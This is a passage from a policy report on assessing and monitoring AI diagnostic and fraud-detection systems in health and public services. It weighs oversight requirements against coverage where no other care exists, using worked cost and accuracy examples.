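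A top-tier project fails the assessment, whatever its total score, if it lacks any of five things: a senior owner, outside validation, tests on subgroups of patients, a way for staff to override the system, or a plan for continuous monitoring. The assessment also covers who will pay the running costs over 24 months and whether the institution can keep its oversight staff. A project with fixable gaps may get temporary authorisation, with at most 60 days to close them. Approval lasts for 12 months, and any update to the model requires a new assessment.

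This is more demanding than most donors' published plans. But a project can still pass without a budget, although oversight often stops when the money runs out. The tool also includes questions about who will monitor the system and how often, but not about how long they would need to detect a given fall in accuracy. A clinic could truthfully report a plan to test 30 patients a month, which is far too few to detect a moderate fall in good time.

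PAHO tells institutions using AI-GUARD to choose the higher tier when they are unsure, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials using its tool to select the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. On a question about risk, the lowest score makes the system look safer, so an institution with little technical knowledge could end up with fewer required safeguards.

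Even capable institutions often leave monitoring until last. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist developed from two AI projects at an English hospital trust and applied to both. At launch, both projects had met all the requirements on data protection and ethics, but the fracture detection system had met 40% of the requirements on monitoring and when to stop, and the prostate scan system 20%. The hospital worked out its monitoring after problems arose. Its own staff gave the scores, and the researchers warn that the checklist has not been shown to predict how well a deployment will go.

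A binding deadline does not guarantee compliance either. US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that NASA was still developing its monitoring for one system, and that the State Department's inventory had no information on appeals for two. The Department of Energy reclassified two systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the rules. That may have been correct, since one was a general office assistant, but it shows that whoever decides a system's category also decides whether the rules apply to it. The rules did have some effect, as the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any system that fell short.

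The Joint Commission has also begun to certify American hospitals for responsible use of AI. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the scheme is voluntary and assesses a hospital's procedures, not its individual AI tools. A certified hospital could still have an inaccurate model.

National rankings are even less useful for judging one deployment. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, compared seven leading indexes of AI readiness and governance and found average correlations of only 33% to 47%. It warns that governments may invest in raising their ranking instead of in real capability. *Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, adds that the rankings do not measure how many automated decisions a government could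 review in a day, or how long it takes to correct a wrong one. Those measures would be a good test of an institution's ability to correct mistakes.

Few if any studies appear to have checked whether high readiness scores lead to fewer failures. PAHO illustrates its scoring with three hypothetical projects. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for AI disease surveillance in poorer countries as a theory for others to test. *Readiness Assessment for AI in Nursing Care Projects* screened 4,748 records for models of AI readiness in health care and found seven relevant publications. Three were one-off surveys, one was a qualitative study, one was an expert's reflections, and two reported no study design.

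Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, which is the right standard. But when they tried their template in four fields, they checked only whether people could use it. To test any of these frameworks, or the minimums above, researchers would need to score institutions before launch and then measure detection times, repair times and harm for several years.

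### When the alternative is no care

If a ministry insists on every minimum, the places with the greatest need may get no system at all. Where nobody within a day's travel can read an X-ray, software whose sensitivity has dropped unnoticed to 60% still finds 60 of every 100 people with tuberculosis. Refusing it because nobody can monitor it could cause more deaths than its errors would.

Oversight also uses money that could extend the service to more people. In the earlier example with invented prices, a clinic costs $10,000 a year to run if a tenth of its patients get a reference test, and $6,400 if none do. The table shows what $1 million a year would buy, before the cost of a central team, assuming there are always more clinics that lack the service.

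| Patients given a reference test | Clinics covered | Cases found a year at 90% sensitivity | Time to detect a fall to 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 156 | 10,100 | Never |
| 1% | 148 | 9,600 | About 8 months |
| 10% | 100 | 6,600 | About 5 weeks |

As long as its average sensitivity stayed above about 58%, the programme without tests would find more cases than the one that tests a tenth of patients. This is a serious argument against demanding the same monitoring everywhere. But testing 1% and pooling the results would preserve most of the extra coverage. Compared with no testing, it would be worth the cost if it prevented a fall of more than about five percentage points in average sensitivity. The best amount of testing therefore depends on how many people are still waiting for a service.

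Even where there is no other care, an unmonitored system can do more harm than good through false alarms. With *p*, *s* and *c* again standing for prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, let *B* be the benefit of finding one case and *C* the harm from one false alarm. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the system does more good than harm if

*psB* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*C*

At 2% prevalence and 90% specificity, the software needs to find only about 10% of cases to be worthwhile if the benefit of finding a case is 50 times the harm of a false alarm. If the ratio is 10, it must find 49%, and if the ratio is 5, it must find 98%.

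If a laboratory test follows every alarm, a healthy person who is flagged loses a few hours, and the ratio is probably high. If the clinic has no laboratory and treats everyone the software flags, healthy people may take months of unnecessary drugs. A clinic that loses its laboratory service, as some in Zambia did after the American aid cuts, may therefore need to reconsider whether to use the software at all.

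False reassurance can also do harm, because people whom the software wrongly clears may stop looking for help. Suppose that without screening, 40% of people with tuberculosis would eventually be diagnosed elsewhere, but only 20% of those wrongly cleared would be. The software would then have to find more than 25% of cases to increase the number diagnosed. This problem doesn't arise where people have no other way to get a diagnosis.

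A district that lacks care now may not always lack it, but a government might delay hiring a nurse there because the district already has an AI service. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so the risk is more a reason to keep recruitment plans separate from AI projects than to refuse the software.

There is little direct evidence on how much AI helps people who otherwise have no care. Think Global Health cites a cross-country analysis that found AI adoption was associated with lower maternal mortality, most clearly where mortality had been highest. This fits the argument for deployment, but countries that adopt AI may also be improving their hospitals in other ways.

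The argument also applies only to services. People may die of tuberculosis if they aren't screened for it, but they are no worse off without an automated system accusing them of fraud. The government may lose money through overpayments, and it can weigh that loss against the harm to people the system wrongly accuses.

### Between full deployment and refusal

A clinic can limit the damage from missed cases by using software to add tests but never to withhold them. Staff would continue their manual procedure of testing everyone with symptoms and also test anyone the software flagged. Suppose the manual procedure finds 60% of cases, and the software finds 80% of the rest. Together they find 92%. If the software got worse without anyone noticing and found only half of the rest, the total would fall to 80%. Even if the software became useless, the clinic would still find 60%. The clinic would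 have to pay for more laboratory tests, and this approach works only where staff keep up the manual procedure.

A ministry can also restrict a system to the groups it has been tested on. If it has been tested only on adults, the software should block scoring for children, because a busy nurse may forget the restriction.

Starting at a few sites is sensible, but a ministry can easily learn less from a small pilot than it expects. Ten clinics testing a random tenth of their patients would need almost a year to find out whether sensitivity was 80% instead of the 90% the supplier promised. If they tested every patient, they would know in about five weeks. They would use the same 3,450 tests as the 100 clinics, at a cost of $34,500, and no patient would depend on the software during that time.

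Before expanding, the ministry could rehearse a failure. It could mix results from a deliberately faulty copy of the software into the monitoring data, without affecting any patient, and time how long the unit took to notice. It could then ask the supplier for a repair and the clinics for a list of the people they would have to call back. The ministry would then have measured values of *D* and *R* while the donor was still there to help.

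Permission to use the system could expire after a year, as under AI-GUARD. But if patients have no other source of care, an automatic shutdown could harm them just because an official forgot to file a form. It would be safer for the expiry date to trigger an outside check that the donor has paid for in advance.

Refusing to deploy a system makes sense when its errors do serious harm, nobody can reverse them in time, and people can manage without it. A fraud-detection system that issues penalties with no human review, no stored evidence and no working appeals process meets all three conditions. An agency that waits until it has these safeguards may lose some money to overpayments, but it can still investigate the most suspicious claims by hand.
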